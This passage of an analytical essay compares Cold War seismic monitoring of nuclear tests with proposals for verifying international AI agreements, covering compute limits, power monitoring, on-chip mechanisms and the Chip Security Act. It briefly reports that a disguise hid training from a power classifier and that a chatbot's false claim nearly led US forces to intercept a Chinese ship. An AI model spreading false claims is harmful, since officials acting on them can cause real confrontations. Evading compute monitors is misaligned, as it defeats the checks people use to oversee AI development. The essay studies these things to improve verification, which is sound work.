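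The government largely followed the advice on seismology. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency began Project Vela in 1959, and seismologists received and spent about as much as the panel had recommended. But the Americans postponed the nuclear explosions indefinitely after the two sides failed to agree on safeguards. Soviet negotiators feared that the Americans would use the explosions to develop weapons, and the Defense Department did plan to attach studies of weapons effects.

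Vela also paid for a worldwide network of standard seismic stations. The panel had wanted modern instruments at 100 to 200 existing stations, and the US Coast and Geodetic Survey equipped about 125, most of them outside the United States. Before installation began in 1961, stations used instruments that responded to different ranges of vibration, so seismologists had trouble comparing their records of the same event. The newly equipped stations all recorded continuously in one format. Their earthquake records gave important support to the theory of plate tectonics, so the money would have been well spent even without a treaty.

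The Berkner panel's advice changed a budget, but the panel was answering a question from the president's science adviser during negotiations. Scientists who publish a statement on their own initiative have no official waiting for their advice.

### How surface waves distinguish explosions from earthquakes

The hardest part of monitoring underground tests was distinguishing them from earthquakes. The 1958 experts had planned to use the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while an earthquake moves it up at some stations and down at others. But background noise often hides the first movement.

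A better method compared two kinds of seismic wave. Body waves travel through the Earth's deep interior, and those recorded at distant stations typically vibrate between once every two seconds and five times a second. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface and vibrate about once every 20 seconds. Seismologists calculate a magnitude from each kind, written mb for body waves and Ms for surface waves. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of an event's size, so one extra unit means waves ten times as large.

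An explosion is small and brief, and puts little of its energy into slow surface waves. An earthquake comes from slip along a fault that may be kilometres long, and produces much stronger surface waves. An event with a much lower Ms than earthquakes with the same mb is therefore probably an explosion. This comparison is called the Ms:mb method.

In Nevada, the average difference was 0.8 units, so the earthquakes' surface waves were about 6.3 times as large (10⁰·⁸). If earthquakes with an mb of 4.5 had an average Ms of 4.0, explosions with the same mb would average about 3.2. The method needs surface waves strong enough to measure, so it is harder to use on small explosions. It also works only for shallow events, but depth alone rules out deep events as explosions because nobody can set off a bomb hundreds of kilometres down.

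Seismologists took several years to make the method dependable. In June 1963, Brune, Espinosa and Oliver published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions in the California-Nevada region. Among events whose faster waves were the same size, most of the earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times as large as the largest from any explosion.

Later studies strengthened the case. Seismologists found that an underground explosion in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of only 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. In 1967, two of them used the method to identify two events in southern Algeria as nuclear explosions. By 1971, results from Nevada indicated that it was reliable below an mb of 4, though these did not come out for several years.

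With records from the standard stations, seismologists could routinely apply the Ms:mb method to events worldwide with an mb of 4.5 or more. About 90% of these events were clearly earthquakes because they occurred more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out to sea, so seismologists needed the method only for the other 10%, which it could identify. Richards and Zavales think this would have been good enough for the kind of treaty governments discussed in the early 1960s, which would have banned underground tests above magnitude 4.75, although the network would have needed more stations in Europe and Asia.

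### Whether the results came in time

Some of Vela's results reached the negotiators. By 1962, researchers had found that seismometers in deep boreholes were five to ten times as sensitive as those at the surface. They had also used better data to lower the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. The earlier estimates had relied on records from 1932 and 1936.

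Each of those earthquakes was a possible false alarm, so American officials could now ask for fewer on-site inspections of suspicious events. In early 1961 they wanted 20 a year in the Soviet Union, and by late 1962 they were willing to discuss 8 to 10. Khrushchev offered two or three. Vela's results probably helped narrow the gap, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also made both governments more willing to compromise.

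Other results were discouraging. An explosion in loose sediment produced a signal only one-seventh as strong as the same explosion in tuff, the volcanic rock in which most American underground tests had taken place. An experimental array in Oklahoma appeared able to detect the equivalent of a one-kiloton explosion (1,000 tons of TNT) from more than 3,000 km away, but to identify an explosion reliably only if it was close to five kilotons or larger. A sceptic could read these findings as reasons to delay a treaty, so research money does not necessarily help the goal its supporters requested it for.

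Funded research could also run late and over budget. In Project Dribble, researchers wanted to measure how much an underground cavity would muffle an explosion. In 1962 they planned to spend a year and $3.2 million on a cavity for a small test. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building it. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign that such a test would be hard for anyone, even without the need for secrecy.

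The Ms:mb method came too late for the first round of negotiations. The study by Brune and colleagues appeared weeks before the partial treaty of 1963, which left underground tests legal. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, but governments returned to negotiating a comprehensive ban only briefly in the late 1970s, and then again in 1994. The method was ready for the 1996 treaty, after a wait of about 25 years.

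Richards and Zavales also conclude that the greatest improvements came from monitoring underground tests after the 1963 treaty, not from the earlier negotiations. This complicates the agenda-setting argument because it suggests that seismologists had lacked explosions to study as well as money. The Geneva experts had only one explosion to work from. The United States carried out a few more in October 1958, then stopped testing until September 1961. In the three decades after the talks failed, several countries carried out more than 1,500 in total. Earlier funding would have bought better instruments, but it might not have produced the Ms:mb method much sooner.

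### Other reasons for the spending

The timing also weakens the claim that naming a goal was enough. The Geneva experts agreed on a mechanism in August 1958, new data undermined it within months, and the Berkner panel's budget was a response to that setback. Barth traces the partial treaty to the two governments' failure to agree on how to detect small underground explosions. The episode that brought seismologists funding therefore also helped prevent a comprehensive ban.

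Someone who favours early proposals could reply that nobody would have cared about the faulty design without the goal, and that the failure showed exactly which research to fund. That is a fair argument for proposing a mechanism and accepting the consequences if it fails. It gives less support to the more cautious approach, announcing a goal but holding back the design, which brought seismology little money between 1954 and 1958.

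The United States also wanted to know about Soviet tests whether or not there was a treaty. Richards and Zavales cite both this need and seismology's apparent failure to support a test ban as reasons for the new research. The government decided to build seven arrays on American soil specifically to detect Soviet tests. American officials presented the worldwide network to host countries as basic science, without disclosing its full surveillance purpose. In 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made better monitoring one of their conditions for supporting the partial treaty.

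These motives cannot be completely separated, but the dates suggest that the negotiations started the spending and that intelligence needs helped keep it going. The Soviet Union did not carry out an underground nuclear test until October 1961, more than two years after the Berkner report, although officials in 1959 could see that such tests might come soon.

AI verification may also get money from people who want it for purposes other than a treaty. Officials want to enforce export controls on chips, and customers may want proof that a company ran the model they paid for. Work on either problem could produce useful tools even if no treaty is expected, though tools that work well enough against a smuggler or a dishonest supplier may fail against a state.

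### Money for AI verification since 2024

A grant may follow a proposal without being influenced by it. Evidence of influence would be a funder citing the proposal, an official repeating a specific idea from it, or a researcher changing projects because of it.

By this test, the Venice statement has had little visible effect on funding. More than two years later, there is no public sign of the global funds its signatories requested.

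Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has invited proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI verification. So a private funder wants this class of methods, but the invitation doesn't show who persuaded Longview to want them.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, initiated a workshop in Berkeley on preparing mechanisms for international AI agreements. About 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits attended. They described their field as tiny and short of people and money, and found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for treaties. They mostly agreed that the first thing to build should be a system in which data-centre operators declare their work and inspectors check the declarations using devices outside the chips and a secure computing centre.

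The workshop seems to have made the engineers more interested in building small demonstrations. But they had already chosen the subject. Naci Cankaya, for example, was already writing up a design for monitoring a data centre's network traffic. The workshop is better evidence that a field was forming than that an earlier statement had created the field.

The participants disagreed on whether working verification methods would change political leaders' decisions. Many people who admit that racing ahead with AI is reckless defend it by saying that rivals would race anyway, and verification would directly answer that argument. But governments currently seem to think that the benefits of moving fast outweigh the risks, and being able to check an agreement may not be enough to change that. If so, AI verification methods could sit unused for years, as the Ms:mb method did.

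A larger workshop followed on 17 May 2026, alongside a computer-security conference. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers. They discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the models or hardware, including by re-running computations and using physical sensors. Much of this would also help a domestic regulator or auditor, so the attendance figure overstates the number of people working towards a treaty. The turnout is a sign of growing interest, but it has no clear link to Venice.

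Government money for verification research is harder to find. In December 2025, Australia announced an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million over four years. The Lowy Institute's September 2026 article *AI needs trust* notes that the new institute has no explicit mandate to work on verification. It calls on the Australian government to fund a dedicated research programme open to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. It argues that Australia would be a credible contributor because it has no leading AI company to favour, and adds that the country hosts 21 facilities of the nuclear test-ban monitoring network.

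One of the article's reasons for funding the programme is that early power-monitoring experiments have given promising results. Here the research came before the request for official money, which reverses the order in the agenda-setting argument. Small teams can do a good deal on their own when an experiment needs only one chip. In 2026, researchers made their progress on power monitoring and exact re-runs without the Venice funds.

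The case for large public funds is stronger for full-scale trials than for prototypes. A private donor may be able to pay for a prototype, but full-scale trials against a determined opponent need a government's budget and cooperation.

### Official texts and talks

Verification has entered some official discussions. The United Nations published *Verification of Frontier AI* in 2025, the year after the Venice statement. The timing fits the agenda-setting argument, but other work could equally have prompted the paper, such as Scher and Thiergart's survey, which also appeared in 2024.

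In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew much wider attention to the idea of slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. The Venice statement, which Anthropic researchers had signed, may have influenced him, but his own explanation refers to recent events. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

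*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the first essay's three-part plan for regulation. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be a credible expert on how fast AI is advancing, but because his company leads the race, his proposal invites questions that one from retired diplomats would not.

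Specialists in verification quickly connected their work to the new debate. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) link to Amodei's essay and describe verification research as essential to making such calls workable. They advise researchers to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. Kingdon would have expected specialists to offer a way to deal with the subject once a prominent figure had raised it. But Panda and McKeon also warn that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI.

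Governments then took up AI at the highest level, but not verification. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages in which the two governments announced the agreement. They are nearly identical, apart from the American preference for the term "super intelligence", and neither mentions verification.

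An incident channel depends on each government being willing to report its own problems. It gives the other side no independent way to check, so it is closer to the emergency-preparedness agreements that the Venice signatories also wanted than to the verification they requested. The resemblance could be a coincidence, since hotlines are an obvious idea with a long Cold War history.

The talks also have more direct explanations. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the leaders' agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) describes a more specific scare in the spring, when American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship because an intelligence report repeated a chatbot's false claim that the ship was carrying materials for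 nuclear weapons. Scientists' warnings may well have contributed to the general concern, but nobody has shown how much.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, came closest to discussing verification. Before the Washington summit, he said that the two countries should move "from opaque to more transparency", according to TechSpot. In November, he said he expected them to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could later help inspectors agree on what to measure. But President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. On 17 November, just before the leaders were due to meet again in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds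 Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made a broader proposal, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Its subjects would include human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These overlap with what scientists have been asking for since 2024, but the overlap doesn't show that the scientists influenced the proposal. "Independent checks" could also mean audits of companies, which would not necessarily reveal whether a government was keeping its promises.

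If the Compact came to include limits on what states may develop, the British presidency would leave about a year to prepare ways of checking compliance. That may be enough for a registry of chips, but Harack and colleagues allow five years for rules on data-centre computation.

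## How new data can discredit an early proposal

New American data undermined the monitoring network that the Geneva experts had recommended less than five months earlier. But much of the evidence against the network also turned out to be wrong.

### A network designed from one explosion

A nuclear test in the atmosphere produces pressure waves, a radio pulse and radioactive debris, but distant instruments can detect a deep underground test only by its seismic waves. Seismology therefore largely determined how many stations the network needed. The experts had records of only one such test, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion that the United States had carried out in Nevada in September 1957, so their estimates for other yields and kinds of rock were extrapolations. The American panel that studied test monitoring in spring 1958, under the physicist Hans Bethe, did not include a seismologist,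 according to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966).

The experts planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by first motion, the direction of the first swing on a seismograph. Since an explosion should produce an upward swing at every station, one clear downward swing identifies an earthquake. Upward swings alone don't prove an explosion, because an earthquake also produces them in some directions, and the stations may all lie in those directions. An event without a clear downward swing would remain suspicious, and inspectors might have to visit the site.

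First motion works only if the signal is strong. When background noise hides the first upward swing of an explosion, an analyst may think the downward swing that follows came first and mistake a bomb for an earthquake. The Western scientists therefore wanted clear signals from at least five stations.

The delegations considered three networks. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts, which Western scientists estimated would identify 90% of 20-kiloton explosions, but only half of 5-kiloton explosions and 5% of 1-kiloton explosions. Two American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that identifying 90% at 1 kiloton would take about 650 posts. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then presented a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. It would identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but only a small percentage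 of those equivalent to 1 kiloton. At 5 kilotons and above, it would leave between 20 and 100 events unidentified each year.

In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville recalls that the two sides failed to agree on a network for 1 kiloton, and the Western side then suggested designing for 5 kilotons. The figure therefore came partly from bargaining over how many posts the Soviet Union would accept. Posts would be about 1,000 km apart in earthquake zones and up to 1,700 km apart in quieter parts of the continents, with some 30 specialists at each.

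James Fisk, who led the Western delegation, wanted the report to list all three networks with their capabilities and limitations, but his Soviet counterpart, Yevgeny Fedorov, would agree only to a report with one. Fisk tried to find out whether Washington would accept the risk that came with Penney's network, and the experts recommended that network even though he got no answer.

The experts' communiqué said that a workable system was technically feasible "with certain capabilities and limitations". Jacobson and Stein suspect that most readers noticed only the first part. They also point out that the experts declined to recommend any system for high-altitude tests, for which they had no explosions to study. The experts did recommend a system for underground tests, based on a single explosion.

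### What the October 1958 tests changed

The United States carried out several more underground tests before the treaty talks opened on 31 October. Two of them, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), produced records good enough for seismologists to check the experts' assumptions. A panel under Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, found two problems.

One was the magnitude of Rainier, which seismologists had put at 4.25 by averaging the readings from seven stations. They had left out three other stations at similar distances that had recorded nothing. Logan and Blanca produced readings at 17 stations, including some temporary ones. The original seven stations gave average magnitudes of 5.0 for Blanca and 4.6 for Logan, while all 17 gave 4.8 and 4.4. The seven stations evidently tended to read high, so the panel lowered Rainier's magnitude to 4.06.

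The correction was small. A drop of 0.19 units means waves about 65% as large (10⁻⁰·¹⁹), and both estimates had a margin of error of 0.4. But weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so the American government concluded that about twice as many earthquakes a year as previously thought were as strong as an explosion of any given yield.

The other problem was that the first motion, or first swing, was smaller than the experts had expected, especially more than 2,000 km away. American scientists also decided that it had to be three times as large as the background noise, while the experts had assumed that twice would be enough.

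Together, the two problems meant that the experts' conclusions about 5 kilotons now held only at about 20 kilotons. According to the American working paper, the number of unidentified events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more would be at least ten times the earlier estimate. Romney told a Senate subcommittee that the increase was closer to fifteenfold. If the total number of earthquakes had only doubled, a fifteenfold increase means that the unidentified share had risen from 10% to about 75%, so the weakness of first motion accounted for most of the increase.

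Romney also gave the subcommittee a range of 700 to 3,000 unidentified events a year. Richards and Zavales report that he placed 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China, while Jacobson and Stein give the upper figure as 600. His numbers are hard to reconcile, since fifteen times the original 20 to 100 is only 300 to 1,500. The Berkner panel, which was looking for ways to improve the network, settled on 1,500 in March 1959.

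| Unidentified earthquakes on land per year, worldwide | 5 kilotons and above | 10 kilotons and above | 20 kilotons and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, August 1958 | 20–100 | no figure | no figure |
| Same network, with the new data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Improved network, with the new data | 300 | 40 | 15 |

The improvements in the last row included 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. Combining many instruments partly cancels random noise, and the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the square root of their number. Ten times as many seismometers would therefore improve the ratio about threefold (√10 ≈ 3.2). The panel also wanted analysts to use clues besides first motion.

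The Americans knew their new evidence was weak. In late November, the scientists who first briefed the negotiators thought the changes were within experimental error. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* covers a meeting of senior officials on 30 December, whose agenda called the data "admittedly inadequate". Fisk told the meeting that further tests could move the figures in either direction. He added that the network's ability to detect explosions had hardly changed, and that the real loss was in its ability to identify them.

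The officials still decided to tell the Soviet delegation within days. Some journalists already knew about the data, and President Eisenhower thought the government had to tell the truth. On 5 January 1959 the Americans presented the data in Geneva without a plan for repairing the network. Jacobson and Stein suggest that some officials doubted the government could agree on a reasonable plan. Killian had just set up the Berkner panel, but the public statement that day didn't mention it.

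James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the announcement "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered". The conference had adopted four treaty articles in its first 28 meetings. It adopted none in the next 43, and then three in a hurry on the last day before a recess. The two sides were also arguing about who would control the inspectors, so the new data was probably not the only cause of the slowdown.

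### A theory for hiding explosions

Theoretical work also damaged the proposal. Edward Teller, the director of the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, opposed a test ban. After the Geneva conference, he asked scientists at Livermore and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to look for ways to cheat the network. They considered exploding a bomb inside a porous container or one that expanded. Albert Latter of RAND, Richard's brother, had the most convincing idea, which was to explode the bomb in a very large cavity.

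An ordinary underground explosion crushes the rock around it. If the explosion is set off in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and the seismic waves are much weaker, an effect called decoupling. At Geneva, Bethe had presented calculations that seemed to show decoupling wouldn't work, but in January 1959 he accepted Latter's theory that it would.

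Latter estimated that decoupling could make the signal 300 times weaker, which lowers the magnitude by about 2.5 units (log₁₀ 300). An American formula from 1959 gave a 10-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 4.65. In a suitable cavity, the same explosion would register about 2.2, far below the magnitude of about 4 at which Romney thought the network would become reliable.

To weaken the seismic signal of a 10-kiloton nuclear explosion by a factor of 300, a government would need a spherical cavity 110 metres across and about 900 metres underground. It would have to remove some 700,000 cubic metres of rock without anyone noticing. Many scientists doubted that this was practical, although later studies concluded that engineers could create such cavities by dissolving underground salt.

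The American government kept the decoupling theory secret for most of 1959, partly to avoid telling the Soviet Union how to cheat. The Berkner panel's report said only that decoupling could weaken signals "by a factor of ten or more", although Bethe had told the panel that the factor might be 700. Jacobson and Stein argue that this secrecy distorted the public debate. Critics of the ban talked about the October data when they were more worried about decoupling, and supporters couldn't respond to that concern because they hadn't heard about it.

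### Two readings of the same records

For most of 1959, the Soviet side treated the experts' report as settled and refused to discuss the new data. It gave way in the autumn, and seismologists and physicists from the three nuclear powers met in Geneva from 25 November to 18 December as Technical Working Group 2. Fisk and Fedorov again led their delegations. The scientists disagreed about the instruments, the data and the theory.

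The argument about instruments began because the English and Russian versions of the 1958 report described the recommended seismograph differently, and each side thought its own instruments fitted the description. The Soviet scientists said the October data was irrelevant because the Americans had recorded it with the wrong kind of seismograph. The Americans quickly built one that fitted the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma next to one like those they had used. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours. The Soviet version showed the first motion much less clearly than the American one, but the Soviet scientists didn't change their position.

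They had a better case on the data. Seismic waves are weak at distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km because of how the Earth's upper mantle bends them. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, left out the stations in this "shadow zone", along with two in California that gave unusually low readings. His average for Blanca was 5.1, while the American average was 4.8. The American scientists objected that he was discarding valid measurements. The shadow zone is real, and including its stations lowers the average. But the mistake with Rainier had also been to leave out stations that recorded little or nothing.

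Each side then fitted a formula to its own version of the data. *M* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

- **American:** *M* = 3.65 + log₁₀ *Y*
- **Soviet:** *M* = 4.2 + (2/3) log₁₀ *Y*

At 1 kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the formulas give 3.65 and 4.2. At 20 kilotons they give 4.95 and 5.07, and at about 45 kilotons they agree. The dispute was therefore mostly about small explosions, which a cheater would be most likely to try.

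Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a difference of 0.55 units means about 3.5 times as many earthquakes (10⁰·⁵⁵). According to Barth, the American scientists estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion, compared with the 1958 estimate of 10,000. Dividing 25,000 by 3.5 gives about 7,000, close to the first Soviet estimate of 7,400. The Soviet scientists reduced their figure to 3,000 in their final report, so the two sides must also have differed over something besides the formulas.

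Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation, told a congressional committee in April 1960 that good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. The uncertainty in extending these counts to the whole world was larger than the change the October tests had caused. Panofsky thought the issue had probably received too much emphasis in the United States.

Bethe had to tell the meeting that his calculation on decoupling from the year before was wrong. He and Albert Latter presented the new theory together, although Bethe supported a test ban and Latter opposed one. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity would have almost no effect on the signal, and another said it might even strengthen the signal. The Soviet delegation eventually accepted the theory but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. The British had supporting results from small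 TNT charges, but no one had tested decoupling with a nuclear explosion.

Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about the wisdom of a ban. The British were a partial exception, siding with the Americans on most points but not on magnitudes or the number of earthquakes. Barth found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists were arguing against their own beliefs. There was so little data that each delegation could defend an interpretation that suited its government.

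### What later measurements showed

Romney said seismologists couldn't distinguish 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China from a 5-kiloton explosion, but by the early 1970s they knew the number was about zero.

Richards and Zavales trace the error to several overly pessimistic estimates. Romney thought about 20,000 earthquakes a year reached magnitude 4, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He expected a network like Penney's to detect events reliably down to magnitude 4 to 4.5. Seismologists would now expect 3 to 3.5, even from a sparser network. They also have better ways to identify events, such as comparing surface and body waves.

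The relation between yield and magnitude changed too. The next table compares the two 1959 formulas with later ones for the American and Soviet test sites. Seismologists didn't always use the same magnitude scale, so the comparison is approximate.

| Formula | 1 kiloton | 5 kilotons | 20 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 1959 | 3.65 | 4.35 | 4.95 |
| Soviet, 1959 | 4.20 | 4.67 | 5.07 |
| Nevada, wet volcanic rock (1981) | 3.92 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
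| Main Soviet test site (1992) | 4.45 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

For Nevada, the later value at 1 kiloton is almost exactly halfway between the two the delegations had argued over. At the Soviet site, where monitoring mattered most to the United States, even the Soviet formula gave values that were too low. Both delegations had been arguing about explosions in one kind of rock at one place.

The first clear sign of this came in December 1961, when the United States set off a small nuclear device called Gnome in salt in New Mexico. American scientists had expected a weaker signal than the same explosion would give in Nevada, but the signal was stronger than Logan's, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded it. But from the seismic records alone, the Americans would have placed Gnome about 130 km underground, instead of its real depth of about 350 metres, and concluded that it was an earthquake.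 The results confirmed Fisk's point that new tests could move the figures either way.

Decoupling also proved harder than the Americans had expected. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1959 and 1960 confirmed that it weakened the seismic signal, but by a factor of less than 300. Project Dribble's costs and delays also suggested that it was difficult. Richards and Zavales conclude that decoupling is a much more limited threat than people believed in 1963.

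The critics in 1959 were right that the experts' method, first motion, was unreliable, but they underestimated what the Geneva network could do. Richards and Zavales estimate that, if built, it would have monitored events about ten times smaller than the United States required.

It is hard to say what the experts should have done differently. The October data was better than the Rainier data because it came from more stations at greater distances, and the Americans could hardly have ignored it. But it raised the number of useful explosions only from one to three, all in the same rock, and a moratorium on testing then prevented anyone from checking the result until September 1961. The full correction took more than a decade, although the bad news had arrived in less than five months.

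### What the new data discredited

New data can discredit a number, the method behind it, the experts who vouched for it or the goal it was meant to serve. In 1959, new data discredited these to very different degrees.

The estimate that the network could identify 90% of events at 5 kilotons held up worse than the rest of the proposal. The American government no longer believed it after January 1959, and the two sides never agreed on a new estimate.

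First motion rightly lost its standing as the main way to identify earthquakes, but the broader method, a network of stations backed by inspections, survived. Negotiators kept using the figure of 170 to 180 posts on land and at sea for the next three years.

The experts lost some authority. According to one account, Eisenhower was furious when he heard about the new data, and Jacobson and Stein think many Americans may have felt betrayed by science. But governments kept consulting the same people, and Fisk, Bethe, Romney and Fedorov all took part in the 1959 meeting. The greater loss was the experts' ability to reach joint conclusions. They had produced a single report in 1958, but in 1959 they agreed only on a list of possible technical improvements and attached three national statements about everything else.

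The damage to the goal of a test ban is the hardest to judge. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, had opposed a separate test ban before the October tests. In December 1958 it used the new data to argue for banning only atmospheric tests at first. The data apparently changed some politicians' minds, while others said it confirmed what they had always thought. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union an atmospheric ban as an alternative to a full ban. That month the Senate voted unanimously to support the negotiations, provided that a treaty included adequate inspection and control. Support for a test ban therefore survived, but the data made it easier to leave out underground tests, as the 1963 treaty did.

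Fisk's original plan might have limited the damage. If the report had listed three networks, the new data would have lowered the estimates for all of them, but readers could have seen that more posts meant better identification. A government that lost confidence in 170 posts could have asked for more, or accepted a higher threshold. Because the report listed only one network, readers could easily conclude that monitoring had failed. But Fisk's plan might also have produced no agreement, because Fedorov had refused to sign a report of that kind.

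### Comparable surprises for AI verification

New data could overturn a compute threshold. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations, and better methods then halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year (an illustrative rate). After two years, a developer could reach the same ability with a quarter of the computation. This would take about a week on the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, instead of 29 days. To catch such a run, the parties would have to lower the limit to 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the data centre's owner would have to account for more than 98% of its chip time instead of 92%.

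Limits on network speed would no longer work if the cross-continental training that start-ups have already done with smaller models became practical for the largest ones. Twenty sites with 500 chips each could then do the work of one data centre with 10,000, and an inspection system that ignored small sites would miss all of them, much as the Geneva network would have missed an explosion in a cavity.

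More efficient training could also undermine the goal of limiting large training runs. The seismic data could not have undermined the goal of a test ban, because there was still reason to ban nuclear explosions however badly the stations performed. A limit on large runs makes sense only while dangerous abilities require them. If small runs became enough, the limit would no longer achieve its purpose, even if inspectors enforced it perfectly. Anyone proposing such a limit would do well to state its purpose separately from the size.

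Some current numbers rest on as little evidence as the Rainier record provided. Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate, that result is consistent (at 95% confidence) with anything from one every 350 hours to one every 1.6 hours, or between about 29 and 6,300 an hour across 10,000 chips. The detector may turn out to be much better or much worse than its first result, and the results could change again with a different chip, as seismologists' results did with a different rock.

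Gargiulo and Kulp unexpectedly found that one disguise hid much of the training from their power classifier. They published the failure with a rule that fixed it, so readers could see that the weakness was repairable, whereas the American government had presented a failure without a fix in January 1959.

New results can also show that a doubted method can work, as the exact re-runs of 2026 did. Someone who dismissed re-running in 2025 because of rounding would have been citing a real problem, as Romney was in 1959, but the objection would have been out of date within about a year.

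## How suspicion of motives can discredit an early proposal: monitoring built into AI chips

A government can also reject a mechanism because it distrusts the people promoting it, however well the mechanism works. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip maker NVIDIA over suspected "backdoors" (hidden ways for outsiders to access or control a chip) in its H20 chip. The regulator published no evidence, but it noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location.

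### Two uses for the same technology

Researchers had two reasons for wanting monitoring built into AI chips. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips record snapshots of a model's weights so that governments could enforce rules at home and check one another's compliance with future agreements. Other researchers wanted to strengthen the export controls that the United States has applied to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Those controls depend on officials being able to find out where a chip goes after its sale and who uses it but, as Ansari notes, provide no way to do so.

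The second reason soon became prominent. In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, presented on-chip mechanisms as a way to manage risks to American national security. It argued that export controls alone work only if they are very broad, and that broad controls hurt American companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes another report that proposed chip mechanisms mainly as an aid to export controls and treated multilateral agreements as a further use.

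Export controls are also an easier use of the technology than treaty verification. A government can enforce its own rules with a mechanism that no other government trusts, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out, so checks on exported chips may be among the first applications. A treaty needs a version that both sides trust, which is harder to build. The technology's reputation is therefore likely to come from its use in export controls.

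### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to stop chip smuggling to China. It would have required advanced chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands.

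Later versions were less demanding. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) extends the deadline to one year and requires chips to be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism". Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose from about four options, so the law might not require any new function in the chip. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, and that a smuggler who knows the date can prepare.

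The dispute within the United States was partly about whether the technology was ready. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes an industry association that includes NVIDIA calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects on security grounds, arguing that location checks would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit.

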